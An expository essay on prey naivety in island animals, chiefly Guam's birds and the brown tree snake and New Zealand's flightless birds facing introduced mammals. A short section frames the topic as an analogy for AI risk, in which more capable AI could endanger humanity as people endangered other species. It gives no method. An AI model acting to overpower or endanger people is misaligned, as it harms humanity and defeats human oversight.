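# Prey naivety on islands and the comparison with humans facing AI

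## What prey naivety is and why islands produce it

Prey naivety is the failure of prey to recognise, or respond effectively to, a predator with which they share no evolutionary history. The best-known cases come from islands. When Charles Darwin visited the Galápagos in 1835, the land birds took so little notice of people that he pushed a hawk off its branch with the muzzle of his gun. A mockingbird landed on the rim of a pitcher he was holding and stayed there when he lifted it. On Charles Island he saw a boy sitting by a well with a switch, killing doves and finches for his dinner as they came to drink.

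Biologists use the term "island tameness" for reduced wariness in animals whose ancestors lived for a long time with few or no predators. Naivety overlaps with tameness but is specific to a predator, so an animal can be naive about one hunter while guarding carefully against another. Darwin saw this in the upland geese of the Falkland Islands, where foxes, hawks and owls also lived. The geese nested on islets, which he took for a precaution against the foxes, yet a sportsman could sometimes shoot more of them in a day than he could carry home. In Tierra del Fuego, where people had long hunted the same species, a goose was nearly as hard to shoot as a wild goose in England.

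Moseby (2015) distinguishes two reasons an animal may be naive. It may have spent its own life away from predators, as captive-bred animals do, or its ancestors may never have evolved alongside a newly arrived predator. People who write about island prey usually mean the second. The two are hard to separate in the field because a bird on an island without cats lacks both inherited and learned defences against them.

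### How isolation wears defences away

The process begins with a shortage of predators. In *How to behave when marooned*, a review of behaviour on islands, Gavriilidi, De Meester and colleagues note that islands hold fewer species than mainland areas of the same size and that large predators are especially scarce on them. Many oceanic islands have no predatory mammals. Prey can reach much higher densities on islands than on the mainland, so they face more competition from their own species but less danger from predators.

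That matters because defences have drawbacks. A lizard hiding in a crevice isn't feeding or courting. Many lizards can also shed the tail when a predator catches them, and the tail thrashes about while the lizard gets away. According to Cooper and Pérez-Mellado (2010), in *Island Tameness*, a lizard that does this loses the fat stored in its tail, runs more slowly, may lay fewer eggs, and drops in social rank. Escaping can be worth these losses where predators are common, but a lizard that sheds its tail too readily where nothing hunts it suffers them for no benefit. Balearic lizards under weak predation do shed their tails less easily.

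Relaxed selection is the weakening of a trait once the danger that maintained it is gone. Carthey and Blumstein's *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World* (2018) distinguishes two drawbacks of a useless defence. The defence uses energy, for example to maintain sense organs and brain tissue, and it takes time from other activities when animals react to predators that are not there. Selection favours individuals that avoid both drawbacks. Even a defence without drawbacks can disappear, because mutations that damage it no longer kill their bearers and may spread by chance. Cooper and Pérez-Mellado cite a simulation in which the ability to recognise predators and flee decayed fastest when escape had large drawbacks and mutations were frequent.

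The easiest loss to measure is in flight distance, which is how close a person can come before the animal runs. Cooper and Pérez-Mellado report that lava lizards on Galápagos islets without cats ran only when a person was, on average, between 0.2 and 1.1 metres away. Tammar wallabies on islands let people come about three times as close as those on the Australian mainland. Flocking also declines, though less than one might expect. A comparison of 46 bird species on 22 islands with their closest mainland relatives found no difference in flocking for 35 species, while ten of the other eleven flocked less on the islands.

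Island animals' bodies change too. Fifteen flightless species native to New Zealand have close relatives elsewhere that can fly. The kākāpō, a flightless New Zealand parrot, also nests on the ground and gives mating calls that a listener can trace to their source. These habits left it badly exposed when people introduced predatory mammals. Failing to recognise predators is only part of the problem, because a kākāpō that recognised a stoat still couldn't fly away.

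Living on an island does not by itself make prey naive. Vancouver Island has plenty of predators, and the marmots there keep about as far from people as their mainland relatives do. Gavriilidi and colleagues mention reindeer on the Norwegian island of Edgeøya that are unusually shy, apparently because polar bears are common. According to Carthey and Blumstein, wallaby populations isolated on islands with some non-mammalian predators kept their ability to respond to mammalian ones, while populations isolated from all predators lost it. One remaining kind of predator seems to be enough to maintain defences against others.

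Most studies find island animals bolder, so the direction of the effect looks secure, but the details are less certain. Gavriilidi and colleagues warn that the distance at which an animal flees also depends on hunger, temperature, the nearness of cover and familiarity with people, and that researchers seldom estimate how much predation an island population suffers. It is also usually unclear how much of the boldness is inherited. One study compared house mice from Gough Island with mice from the mainland United States and found that the difference in boldness persisted in the next generation, which suggests a genetic cause. In the master's thesis *Prey Naiveté*, Cox (2007) complained that the idea had become "a biological truism that receives little study". In *Knocking on Heaven's Door*, Gérard, Jourdan and colleagues (2016) were still saying that biologists had rarely tested naivety on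 islands, and then only long after the predator had arrived, when the most naive populations may already have vanished.

### Three levels of naivety

Banks and Dickman (2007), in *Alien predation and the effects of multiple levels of prey naiveté*, proposed three levels of naivety, according to where the prey's defence fails. Biologists had at first treated naivety as all or nothing.

At level 1 the prey does not recognise the predator. Researchers have tested this directly in the Balearic lizard. The species is native to Menorca, in the Balearic Islands, but there it now lives only on the islets off the coast, probably because predators that people brought in ancient times wiped it out on the main island. In *From tameness to wariness*, Mencía, Ortega and Pérez-Mellado (2017) put lizards one at a time into tanks lined with paper that carried the scent of one of three snakes, or no scent,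 and recorded their behaviour for 15 minutes. They tested 24 lizards from each of three islets and found no significant difference between the snake scents and the clean paper on any measure. Italian wall lizards, which people introduced to Menorca and which live all over it, did react to the scent of the false smooth snake, which is known to eat lizards. They waited longer before walking, moved slowly and waved their tails.

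In the same experiment, the Moroccan rock lizard, another introduced species, also ignored the scents of all three snakes, even though it lives alongside them on the main island. Its populations there are small and local, but it has not died out. A lizard can evidently survive without reacting to the smell of snakes, though this one may have other ways of noticing them or staying out of their reach.

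At level 2 the prey recognises danger but does the wrong thing. New Zealand mudsnails in North America respond to the chemical traces of crayfish by hiding under rocks or burrowing into the stream bed. This protects them from fish, but crayfish are often under the rocks too and eat the snails in large numbers, according to unpublished data in *Predator–prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions* (Sih, Bolnick and colleagues, 2010).

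At level 3, the prey responds in the right way but too weakly. Carthey and Blumstein give the example of prey that a new predator outruns, but don't name a species. The European water vole is a possible example, though the line between levels 2 and 3 is blurred. It has an innate fear of the American mink, which people introduced to Europe, and hides in its burrow, but female mink are small enough to follow it in. Sih and colleagues call this an inappropriate response, which would put the vole at level 2. But the burrow should still keep out anything larger than a female mink, so one could equally say that the vole responds correctly and the burrow doesn't protect it well enough.

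Later work added a fourth level for prey that overreact, for example by hiding so long that they lose feeding time. Carthey and Blumstein expect extinction to be most likely where prey do not recognise the predator at all, because those populations have the most to learn or evolve before they can cope with it. They say their predictions still need formal testing.

### Why continents produce less of it

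Introduced predators have done more damage on oceanic islands and in fresh water than on continental land. In *Naiveté and an aquatic–terrestrial dichotomy in the effects of introduced predators*, Cox and Lima (2006) explained this pattern using predator archetypes, which are groups of predators that look, smell or hunt enough alike for one defence to work against all of them. Biologists often use the taxonomic family as a rough proxy for an archetype. Prey that evolved with one member of an archetype should be able to cope with another the first time they meet it.

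On this account, continental land animals are seldom naive because their faunas have mixed repeatedly as ranges shifted and land connections opened. Most prey there descend from animals that had to deal with many kinds of predator, so a predator new to a continent is usually a new species of a familiar kind. Islands missed most of this mixing, and so did many lakes and rivers, where the land between watersheds keeps aquatic predators apart. The notorious introductions that Sih and colleagues list fit the argument fairly well: the brown tree snake on Guam, trout in alpine lakes, and Nile perch in Lake Victoria.

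They also list the red fox in Australia, which is a continent but was long isolated. Australia makes a useful test because people brought the dingo there about 4,000 years ago and the cat far more recently. In *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?*, Carthey and Banks (2012) asked households beside national parks in Sydney about bandicoots, native marsupials that come out of the bush at night and leave conical holes in lawns. Yards with dogs had fewer fresh holes than yards without pets, but cats made no difference. Most owners kept their dogs indoors at night, so the dogs were probably not just chasing the bandicoots off. Long experience of dingoes seems to have prepared the bandicoots for dogs, which are close relatives. The evidence is modest, because only 227 of 2,000 households replied and the study relied on what residents reported.

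The *Supplementary material from "Australian native mammals recognize and respond to alien predators"* takes a broader view, summarising 94 responses to predator cues. It finds that native mammals consistently recognise foxes, again perhaps because of the dingo, but also that they recognise cats, which the dingo does not obviously explain. Foxes and cats are largely responsible for Australia's record of mammal extinctions and declines, the worst in the world. We cannot infer from recognition today how the animals behaved at first contact, and recognition has not been enough to keep the survivors safe.

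### When naive prey escape

An archetype helps prey only if the new predator resembles a familiar one. Sih and colleagues argue that some prey can survive even a completely unfamiliar predator, and that much depends on which cues they use. A specific cue, such as the scent of one kind of predator, doesn't help them detect a different kind. A general cue, such as any large moving object or the chemicals that leak from an injured animal, can still alert them, but it also causes false alarms. Prey that can easily escape at the last second do better with specific cues, particularly if food is scarce and far from cover, while prey that struggle to escape do better with general ones, because they are less likely to survive missing a threat. By the same logic, prey on an island with few predators should do badly by relying on general cues, since nearly every alarm would be false.

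Responses also differ in how many predators they work against. Some mayflies flee stoneflies, which hunt along the stream bed, by swimming up into open water, where fish are more likely to eat them. Keeping still or staying under cover is a cruder defence, but it gives some protection against most predators. This is why Sih and colleagues do not treat a lack of shared history with a predator as necessarily fatal.

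An introduced predator may also be naive. It may not know how to catch the local prey or avoid the local top predators, and introduced predators very often fail to establish themselves. Sih and colleagues suggest that the famous disasters may be the relatively rare cases in which novelty favoured the invader. They expect novelty to favour an invader when it comes from a community much like the one it enters, except that the invaded community has nothing resembling the invader. A mainland cat introduced to an island would fit, because it has hunted birds before and the island's birds have no history with cats.

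That advantage can compound. Predators get more food from prey that do not react than from prey that hide, so the predator population grows. In simple predator–prey models with a time lag, a high attack rate can push the predator population well above what the habitat can support. The prey population then crashes, and the predators either crash too or spread into new areas where the prey are still naive.

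### The question about AI

Some writers on AI risk compare humanity with these island animals, arguing more broadly that AI more capable than people would endanger humanity as humanity has endangered other species. The comparison depends on whether people resemble the island animals in the ways that mattered, and what that would imply about their chances. Humanity is the incumbent here, the species already in place when a newcomer arrives, as the native birds of Guam were before the brown tree snake. Estimating the incumbent's odds from past cases also requires a reference class, the set of cases a forecaster considers similar enough to the new one to base the estimate on. The odds are poor if the class includes only animals from predator-free islands that met an established mammal or snake, but much better if it includes every predator introduction, since many failed.

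## Guam's birds and the brown tree snake

Guam is a United States territory in the western Pacific, 45 kilometres long and more than 2,000 kilometres from New Guinea, the Philippines and Japan. Before people came, land animals could reach it only by flying or by drifting as eggs on floating vegetation, and no bird-eating snake had reached it. *The Disappearance of Guam's Wildlife* (Rodda, Fritts and Chiszar, 1997) reports that excavations on the neighbouring island of Rota suggest prehistoric settlers and their animals wiped out about half the native birds there, and that Guam presumably lost a similar share. The remaining species survived frequent typhoons and the bombardment of the Second World War with no known losses. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, nearly all of them disappeared from the forests.

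### The snake's spread and the birds' retreat

The brown tree snake is a slender climber that hunts at night and kills by constriction and a mild venom. Most on Guam are about a metre long or less, though the largest exceed three metres. The species is native to eastern Indonesia, New Guinea, the Solomon Islands and the northern and eastern coasts of Australia. The National Research Council's *The Scientific Bases for Preservation of the Mariana Crow* (1997) traces Guam's snakes to the Admiralty Islands, north of New Guinea, where the Allies had gathered large amounts of equipment during the war. Salvagers shipped much of it to or through Guam in the late 1940s. A snake asleep inside a vehicle could have gone unnoticed during loading and unloading, then crawled off after dark.

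*Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* estimates that Guam's brown tree snakes descend from ten or fewer founders, possibly from a single pregnant female. The University at Buffalo's *How an invasive snake took over Guam* (2026) describes a study suggesting that these inbred snakes have more genetic diversity than expected, which may help explain how they did so well.

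The snakes didn't breed fast. Clutches on Guam usually hold three or four eggs, and dense populations took decades to build up across the island. But survival must have been very high. One rough estimate puts the population at two snakes in 1949 and about two million in the early 1980s, which would mean it doubled about every 21 months for more than 30 years.

The first reliable report of the brown tree snake on Guam dates from 1953. Over the following years, people near the harbour and in the centre of the island encountered large snakes increasingly often. In the 1960s wildlife officials noticed that the southern third of the island had no birds. By the end of the 1970s the southern two-thirds had none, and by 1985 most bird species were either gone or confined to small pockets at the northern tip.

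The snake had spread across the whole island by 1969, but the northern birds showed no obvious decline for more than ten years. The National Research Council attributes the delay to a peak in snake numbers that moved north over time. By its account, the northern birds collapsed when the peak reached them, long after the first snakes had arrived.

### Why suspicion fell elsewhere

Biologists had good reasons to suspect causes other than the snake. After World War II, people had used large amounts of pesticide on Guam to control mosquitoes, and DDT had poisoned birds in North America. Disease was the leading theory. Introduced diseases had ravaged Hawaii's birds, and Guam also had introduced mosquitoes that could carry them.

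Biologists also had reasons to doubt that a snake was killing off Guam's birds. Snakes eat when prey is plentiful, go without food when it is scarce, and reproduce slowly, so their numbers normally follow those of their prey. Rattlesnake numbers, for example, usually rise because rodent numbers have risen. Nobody had documented a snake destroying a whole forest's birds. The brown tree snake is also very hard to see, because it moves slowly through foliage at night and looks much like a vine. Few visitors to Guam ever notice one.

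So Guam's wildlife agency hired Julie Savidge, a bird pathologist, to find the disease.

### How Savidge tested the rival causes

Savidge reported her disease work in her doctoral thesis, *The Role of Disease and Predation in The Decline of Guam's Avifauna* (1986). She sampled domestic, native and introduced birds for bacteria, viruses and parasites. She isolated no viruses, saw no parasites in the blood slides and did not consistently find any harmful bacterium. Examination of 105 carcasses showed no sign of a disease circulating among the species she studied.

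A disease might still have been killing birds out of sight. To check, she put out healthy birds from the American mainland and white-eyes (small songbirds) from the nearby island of Saipan. She exposed 106 of them to any disease-carrying insects in the habitat of the remaining native birds, and protected another 80. About a third of the birds also received a drug that suppresses the immune system, which should have made any infection easier to detect. If a disease had been killing Guam's birds, the exposed group should have died more often, but the death rates did not differ significantly. Many of the drugged birds died, but from various causes. Pesticide specialists who worked with her also found no evidence that pesticides were responsible.

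The evidence that the snake caused the decline was much stronger. *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (Savidge, 1987) showed that the snake's spread across Guam matched the retreat of the forest birds. The snake was also the only known bird predator found on Guam but not on the neighbouring islands, where bird populations had stayed fairly stable.

Because a match on a map is only a correlation, Savidge also measured predation directly. *Brown Tree Snakes and Bird Extinctions on the Island of Guam* (D'Avanzo and Musante, 2004) describes her method. She hung traps one to three metres above the ground, each containing a live quail with seeds and water. A hinged door let predators in but not out. She used 15 to 30 traps at each of seven sites and left them for up to 14 days. Birds were already extinct or rare at three of the sites, declining at two and stable at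 two. One of the stable sites was Cocos Island, an islet off the south coast that the snake had not reached.

Snakes took few or none of the quail where bird populations were stable. At three forest sites in northern Guam they took 100%, 90% and 72%. At one of these, snakes had visited most of the traps within four days and all of them within eleven.

Comparing sites in this way could mislead, because snakes in a forest that has already lost its birds may be hungrier and so more willing to enter a trap. Heavy losses would then partly be a result of the birds' disappearance. Sites also differ in habitat. Better evidence comes from forest near the flight line of Andersen Air Force Base, one of the last places the snakes invaded, where birds were still declining. Savidge recorded no snake predation there in September 1984, but by December it had reached 56%.

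*High Nest Predation by Brown Tree Snakes on Guam* (Conry, 1988) reports something similar for a wild bird at the same base, the Philippine turtle-dove, an introduced species that was still common enough to study. In forest, a nest with eggs had a 76.9% chance of surviving each day, and a nest with chicks had a 92.8% chance. Each stage lasts about 17 days, so a nest had about a 1.2% chance of surviving the egg stage and then about a 28% chance of surviving the chick stage, for an overall success rate of 0.3%. Mourning doves in North America, which breed in much the same way, have average success rates between 46% and 70%.

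Conry had only 12 forest nests, and he inferred snake predation from nests that were empty but undisturbed, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The change over time is stronger evidence. The estimated success rate of doves nesting on the steel sides of aircraft shelters fell from 19.5% in 1984 to 2.5% in 1986, by which time snakes had become very common near the site.

Small mammals had declined too. Savidge found 94% fewer of them at field sites where researchers had trapped before the snakes came. Introduced birds declined along with native ones, which was also evidence against the idea that introduced birds had displaced the native ones.

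When she presented her conclusion to the American Ornithologists' Union in 1983, some of the audience didn't believe it. A commentator devoted a column to the pesticide theory the following year. Rodda and colleagues say the sheer number of snakes decisively convinced many sceptics. Trapping and mark-recapture studies implied a peak of roughly 100 snakes per hectare, whereas large snakes elsewhere reach at most 1 to 10 per hectare away from water and dens.

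So many snakes affected people as well. By 1997 snakes climbing on power equipment had caused about 1,500 power cuts, one of which left 125,000 people without electricity for around eight hours. Snakes also came into houses at night and bit sleeping infants, apparently trying to eat them.

Savidge's announcement came more than 30 years after the snake arrived. Within another two years, most of the forest birds were gone or reduced to remnants.

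### Which birds disappeared and which held on

In *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake*, the fullest analysis of the decline, Wiles, Bart and colleagues (2003) used two sets of bird surveys from northern Guam covering 1976 to 1998. They concluded that the snake had severely affected 22 of the island's 25 resident bird species, including 17 of the 18 native ones. Most of the declines in the north occurred between about 1976 and 1986. A 90% decline took 8.9 years on average along roadside survey routes, but only 1.6 years at one 100-hectare forest site.

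The smallest and most abundant birds disappeared first, according to the National Research Council. Wiles and colleagues also found that larger species lasted longer, although size seems to have only delayed their loss. The Mariana crow, for example, was one of the last forest birds to disappear. Species that laid large clutches also lasted longer, but the most important factor was whether a bird could nest and roost where snakes were scarce.

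The survivors fit that description. The island swiftlet nests in caves. The Micronesian starling survives mainly at Andersen Air Force Base, where it breeds in lamp posts, metal typhoon shutters and nest boxes. *Gape‐limited invasive predator frequently kills avian prey* reports a population of about 1,500. The starling's nests are fairly safe, but about 75% to 95% of the young die in the first weeks after leaving them, mostly because of snakes and cats.

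Published counts of the losses vary, mainly because they cover different birds and dates. The American Ornithological Society's *Tracking Guam's Snake Survivors* lists ten of twelve native forest birds as lost, leaving the swiftlet and the starling. In 1997, Rodda and colleagues counted nine of twelve because the crow was still alive. Some accounts give eight of eleven, which is the 1997 count with one lost species left out, most likely the nightingale reed-warbler, a bird that lived in Guam's wetlands.

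The other common figure, 13 of 22, covers all native breeding birds, including seabirds and wetland birds. The National Research Council says thirteen were lost wholly or mainly to the snake, but its summary lists nine forest birds and three seabirds, which makes twelve. Adding the crow, which was lost later, would make thirteen. Another four of the 22 disappeared before the snake arrived, or at least for reasons that nobody can link to it. Most of the thirteen losses are extirpations, meaning the species survives elsewhere. The Council lists only two of the thirteen as species unique to Guam, and three as unique subspecies.

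The loss of birds also matters for the trees. *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption* reports that the undisturbed limestone forest of the Mariana Islands, which include Guam, has about 45 native tree species, and that about 70% of them rely mainly on birds to spread their seeds. The only native fruit-eating bird left on Guam is the starling, which survives in one small urban population.

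### How much of the loss was due to naivety

The direct evidence that Guam's birds were behaviourally naive comes from an accident in a laboratory aviary, where Savidge kept some bridled white-eyes while she was still looking for the disease. These birds sleep side by side. One night a brown tree snake got in and ate three of the six birds on a branch before she discovered it. The other three were still sitting next to its snout. Rodda and colleagues infer that white-eyes on Guam, unlike birds elsewhere, never evolved the habit of waking or flying off when a snake eats their neighbour.

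This story is about six captive birds on one night, and nobody ran the same test on white-eyes from an island with snakes. The three survivors may have been asleep, in which case their behaviour does not show that they would fail to recognise a snake when awake. The National Research Council calls Guam's small birds poorly equipped with defences against snakes, but it also says that no specific research had examined whether birds in Australia and New Guinea have defences that protect them from the brown tree snake. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how unusual Guam's birds were. The trap experiment does not help, because a caged quail cannot escape however wary it is.

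Rodda and colleagues nevertheless put the lack of shared evolutionary history first among the proposed reasons for the disaster. They may be right about roosting adults, but their case is weaker for nests. The turtle-dove is native to the Philippines, where other snakes of the brown tree snake's genus live, so its ancestors had some history with climbing snakes. It may have lost some of any inherited defences during two centuries on Guam. Still, almost all of its forest nests failed. Eggs can't flee, and a flimsy twig platform less than two metres up is easy for a snake to reach.

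Birds that have always lived alongside the brown tree snake probably lose nests to it too. The National Research Council cites a study of a nectar-feeding bird in Australia whose nestlings disappeared between dusk and dawn in the warmer months. In the coolest months, when the snake is least active, they disappeared half as often.

A clearer difference between Guam and the snake's native range is the number of snakes. On Malaita, in the Solomon Islands, searchers saw brown tree snakes at 5% of the rate the same people did on Guam. The supply of food for young snakes explains this better than a lack of predators, which D'Avanzo and Musante list among the reasons for the snake's success. The National Research Council points out that the animals that eat the snake on Malaita also live on Guam. Young snakes eat mostly lizards, and in the native range many seem to die because there is too little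 prey small enough for them. Guam's forests had plenty of small prey. Even with snakes present, Rodda and colleagues counted an average of 13,290 lizards per hectare, weighing 33.7 kilograms in all, compared with about one kilogram in a similar forest in lowland Peru.

The abundant lizards also explain how the snakes could keep eating birds until almost none were left. A predator that depends on one kind of prey usually runs short of food before it catches the last of them, so its numbers fall and the remaining prey get some relief. Guam's birds got no such relief, because a snake can grow to breeding size on small lizards alone, and larger snakes also ate rats, shrews and poultry. At the peak there were about four snakes for every bird, even on a generous estimate of how many birds there had been. Snake numbers fell by as much as half within three years of the collapse in the north, but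 snakes were still about ten times as dense as in their native range. In 1995 forest plots held nearly 400 lizards for each snake.

Birds had few places to hide from the snakes, which hunted at night, when birds were roosting or sitting on eggs, and could climb almost anywhere in the forest. Savidge found refuges only in towns, on concrete or metal structures, and in savanna. This fits Wiles and colleagues' finding that survival was associated with where a bird nested and roosted. None of the traits they linked to survival measures whether a bird recognised snakes.

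Naivety may well have made the early stages worse. The National Research Council thinks that small, poorly defended birds helped the snake population grow, which is the compounding effect that Sih and colleagues describe. But with 100 snakes per hectare, wary birds would also have struggled to raise enough young. Nobody measured how wary Guam's birds were before they disappeared, so no one can now tell how much of the loss was due to naivety.

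### Snake control and bird recovery

Much of the effort since then has gone into keeping the snake off other islands. Guam is a transport hub, and the United States spends several million dollars a year inspecting cargo that leaves it. Inspectors set traps around ports and airports, search fences at night and use dogs, which find 60% to 90% of the snakes that testers hide in cargo. Some snakes still got through. The National Research Council lists seven confirmed in Hawaii between 1981 and 1994, and more than 30 reported sightings on Saipan since 1985. By 2024 the snake had still established itself only on Guam and some of its offshore islets.

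Trapping works over small areas. In 1995 federal staff caught 6,134 snakes, mostly around ports and airports. At 50 snakes per hectare, that is the number living on about 123 hectares, and Guam covers about 54,000 hectares. Barriers can keep snakes from returning to a cleared area. One design, a wall just over a metre high with an overhanging ledge and an electrified strip, withstood more than 1,000 attempts by snakes to cross it. In fenced one-hectare plots, researchers kept snakes at about 5% of their usual numbers, and lizards increased. Biologists also put electric barriers around the trunks of trees where crows were nesting. More eggs survived, but few chicks lived to leave the nest.

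Some biologists had hoped that removing only the snakes large enough to swallow birds would let bird populations recover. Research reported by Virginia Tech (2024) makes this look doubtful. Around half the birds that snakes kill go uneaten, apparently because snakes routinely attack birds too large for them to swallow, so a snake too small to eat a starling can still kill one.

Poison is the main hope for whole forests. The painkiller paracetamol is toxic to brown tree snakes, and 80 milligrams fits inside a dead mouse. Cook's *Snakes that trigger blackouts in Guam are being targeted with painkiller-laced mice* describes trials in two forest areas of about 55 hectares each. Helicopters dropped 36 mice per hectare on paper strips that caught in the branches, where snakes would find them. Researchers planned four or five drops at some sites, aiming to cut the amount of bait snakes took by more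 than 80%. *Guam fights its invasive brown tree snakes by dropping dead mice* (2026) reports that 11 of 30 radio-tagged snakes died during the treatment in one study. That is a useful reduction but far from eradication, and the snakes are still on Guam in 2026.

Two of the lost birds survived because people took them into captivity in time. Conservationists released the flightless Guam rail on two other islands, Rota and Cocos Island, where it now lives in the wild. In 2019 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved it from "extinct in the wild" to "critically endangered". In 2024 conservationists released nine Guam kingfishers on Palmyra Atoll, thousands of kilometres to the east. Neither programme has yet found a way to return birds to Guam's forests, which are still full of snakes.

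The Guam Department of Agriculture chose Cocos Island as a safe place for the rail, partly because it had no cats, pigs or deer and seemed small enough to keep snakes under control. *Limitations of invasive snake control tools* (Siers, 2024) reports that people discovered a new population of brown tree snakes there in October 2020. Researchers put out 1,250 poisoned baits and watched them with cameras, but no snake took one. Coconut crabs and monitor lizards removed most of the baits. Traps caught only one snake in more than 10,000 trap-nights, according to The Wildlife Society's *When brown treesnakes don't take the bait*. The islet still has plenty of live lizards and birds, which probably makes the dead mice used as bait unattractive to the snakes. Searching at night and catching the snakes by hand has worked there.

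## Flightless birds and introduced mammals across the world's islands

On Guam the introduced predator was a snake, but on most islands introduced mammals have done the worst damage. Remote islands rarely have native land mammals. *Direct Impacts of Seabird Predators on Island Biota other than Seabirds*, by Drake, Bodey and colleagues, describes how Darwin looked for one on any island more than 300 miles from a continent or large continental island and found none. New Zealand's only native land mammals are bats. People brought rats there mostly by accident and cats and pigs on purpose. In the 1880s settlers also released stoats, small relatives of the weasel, hoping they would control rabbits.

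### How mammals caught island birds

Before people arrived, eagles, falcons and harriers hunted New Zealand's ground birds from the air, mainly by sight. A bird with mottled plumage that kept still under cover could easily escape notice, and one that came out only at night avoided most of these hunters. Neither habit helps much against mammals, because cats, rats and stoats all hunt at night, and rats and stoats find much of their food by smell. A bird that freezes when a stoat comes near is naive at level 2, because its response protects it only from a different kind of hunter.

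A flightless bird usually has to nest on the ground, in a burrow or among tree roots. Its eggs and chicks stay there for weeks, giving off scent, and a stoat is thin enough to get into most holes. Drake and colleagues note that cats and foxes can eat their prey at any age, whereas rats and pigs can often eat only eggs or chicks. An island with both cats and rats can therefore lose adults and young at the same time.

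Introduced predators can kill many birds without depending on them for food. Drake and colleagues cite a study of ship rats in Galápagos thorn scrub, where only 15% of the rats had eaten birds, and birds made up 6% of those rats' diet. That was still enough to account for the loss of 34 birds per hectare every month.

Introduced prey can also keep predators numerous while native birds disappear, much as lizards did for the snakes on Guam. Where people have released rabbits or rats, cats eat mainly those, so cat numbers need not fall as birds become scarce. Medina (2011) found that cats did more harm on islands where people had also introduced prey. By contrast, the foxes that fur traders released on many of the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, had little to eat except nesting birds. On many of these islands, the foxes wiped out the birds and then died out themselves.

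### Moa and the first New Zealanders

Moa were flightless birds, and the largest weighed more than 200 kilograms. New Zealand had nine species when Polynesian settlers arrived in about 1280, and all were extinct within roughly two centuries. People hunted them heavily and ate their eggs, leaving large deposits of bone and eggshell at early camp sites.

Nobody recorded how moa reacted to people. The main predator of adult moa had been Haast's eagle, which attacked from the air, so moa may well not have recognised people or dogs as dangerous at first. But hunters would have had other advantages even over wary birds. *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands* (Lemoine, Sayol and Faurby, 2026) notes that the giant moa was easy to see and provided a lot of food. It also lists very large flightless birds that died out on continents, probably because people hunted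 them. These include the Asian giant ostrich and the Australian mihirung, which had both lived alongside large predators.

Moa also bred slowly. They took years to mature and seem to have laid only one or two eggs at a time. If a female raised, on average, one daughter to breeding age every ten years, the population would shrink whenever more than a tenth of the adult females died in a year. A few bands of hunters could kill that many even if most moa fled. Other islands had similar losses. Cooke, Sayol and colleagues (2023) write in *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* that even small human populations quickly devastated island birds.

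### The kākāpō, rats and stoats

The kākāpō lived beside the Pacific rat for about 600 years after Polynesians brought the rat to New Zealand. The bird lost much of its range in that time, as people hunted it with dogs and burned forest, but it was still common in the wetter forests of the South Island in the nineteenth century. Its population there collapsed after stoats, ship rats and cats spread.

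The kākāpō was suited to a country where its predators were birds of prey. It feeds at night, has moss-green plumage and freezes when disturbed. But it also has a strong, musty smell, which can help mammals find it. The female raises the chicks alone, so she has to leave them unattended for long periods at night while she feeds. She breeds only every two to four years, when certain trees fruit heavily. Rats can take eggs and small chicks, while stoats and cats can also kill the mother.

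In the 1890s the conservationist Richard Henry moved several hundred birds, mostly kākāpō and kiwi, to Resolution Island, off New Zealand's south-west coast. Stoats had reached it by about 1900, evidently by swimming. A larger population of kākāpō survived on Stewart Island, in the far south, which had cats and rats but no stoats. Biologists found these birds in 1977, and within a few years cats were killing about half of the monitored adults each year. The biologists moved the survivors to islands without cats or stoats. By 1995 they knew of only 51 living kākāpō.

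The kākāpō was probably no more naive when the stoat arrived than when the Pacific rat did. The newer predators could kill birds that the Pacific rat could not, and they arrived within a few decades of one another. Freezing is a poor defence against a cat, but the kākāpō would have been vulnerable even with a better one, because it was heavy and flightless, left its chicks alone and bred only every few years.

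### The Stephens Island wren

The Stephens Island wren is famous as the species that a single cat discovered and exterminated. This tiny, apparently flightless songbird lived on an island of about 1.5 square kilometres in Cook Strait, between New Zealand's two main islands. In 1894, the year the island's lighthouse began operating, a cat started bringing dead wrens to the keepers' houses. David Lyall, an assistant keeper, passed specimens on, and ornithologists described the bird as a new species. By March 1895 a newspaper had reported it extinct. Later writers called the cat Tibbles and described Lyall as its owner.

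Ross Galbreath and Derek Brown used documents from the time to correct this story in 2004. The island soon had many cats, probably descended from at least one pregnant female that had gone wild. One cat may have caught most of the wrens that reached collectors, but nobody can show that it killed the rest. Drake and colleagues cite this work and therefore blame feral cats in general. They date the extinction to 1894, though a few wrens may have survived a little longer.

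The wren's earlier history matters more to the question of naivety than the number of cats. Its bones have been found on both main islands, so it was once widespread, but it probably disappeared from them after the Pacific rat arrived. Stephens Island had no rats, and by 1894 it held every wren still alive. A colony of cats would have endangered a tiny flightless bird confined to one island whether or not it recognised them. Lyall, one of the few people who saw the wren alive, reported that it ran among the rocks like a mouse, too quickly for him to hit with a stick or a stone. It was evidently not tame towards people, but it may still have failed to notice cats in the dark.

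### How many species disappeared

New Zealand has lost 40–50% of its native bird species since people arrived. *Responses of New Zealand forest birds to management of introduced mammals* attributes more than half of those extinctions to introduced predatory mammals.

Totals for the whole Pacific are less certain because many extinct birds left no known remains. Cooke and colleagues estimated the missing species with a statistical model. They related the extinctions known from fossils on 1,488 islands in 69 archipelagos to the islands' environments and to how thoroughly researchers had searched for fossils. They then estimated how many extinctions researchers would have found if they had studied every archipelago as closely as New Zealand. For the Pacific, they estimated about 875 extinct bird species, with a credible range of 773 to 973. Around 554 of these species remain undiscovered.

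The estimated number of bird extinctions in the Pacific depends more on the model than on the bones found. Earlier estimates ranged from about 800 to more than 2,000, partly because researchers drew the boundaries of the Pacific differently and counted different groups of birds. For the whole world, Cooke and colleagues estimate about 1,430 bird extinctions over the past 126,000 years, or one species in nine. They assumed that no undiscovered extinctions occurred on continents, which probably makes their total too low.

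Bird extinctions came in waves that followed human settlement. The largest wave peaked around 1300, when people were reaching New Zealand and the islands of the eastern Pacific. Birds were then dying out at about 80 times the natural rate. Cooke and colleagues describe these birds as naive. But within a few generations the settlers hunted, cleared forest and brought pigs, dogs and rats, so the timing suggests that people were responsible but doesn't show which of these things did the most harm.

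*Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (Doherty, Glen and colleagues, 2016) links introduced predators to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species since 1500. These 142 species make up 58% of all extinctions in the three groups over that period. The paper identifies another 596 threatened species at risk from introduced predators, of which 81% live only on islands.

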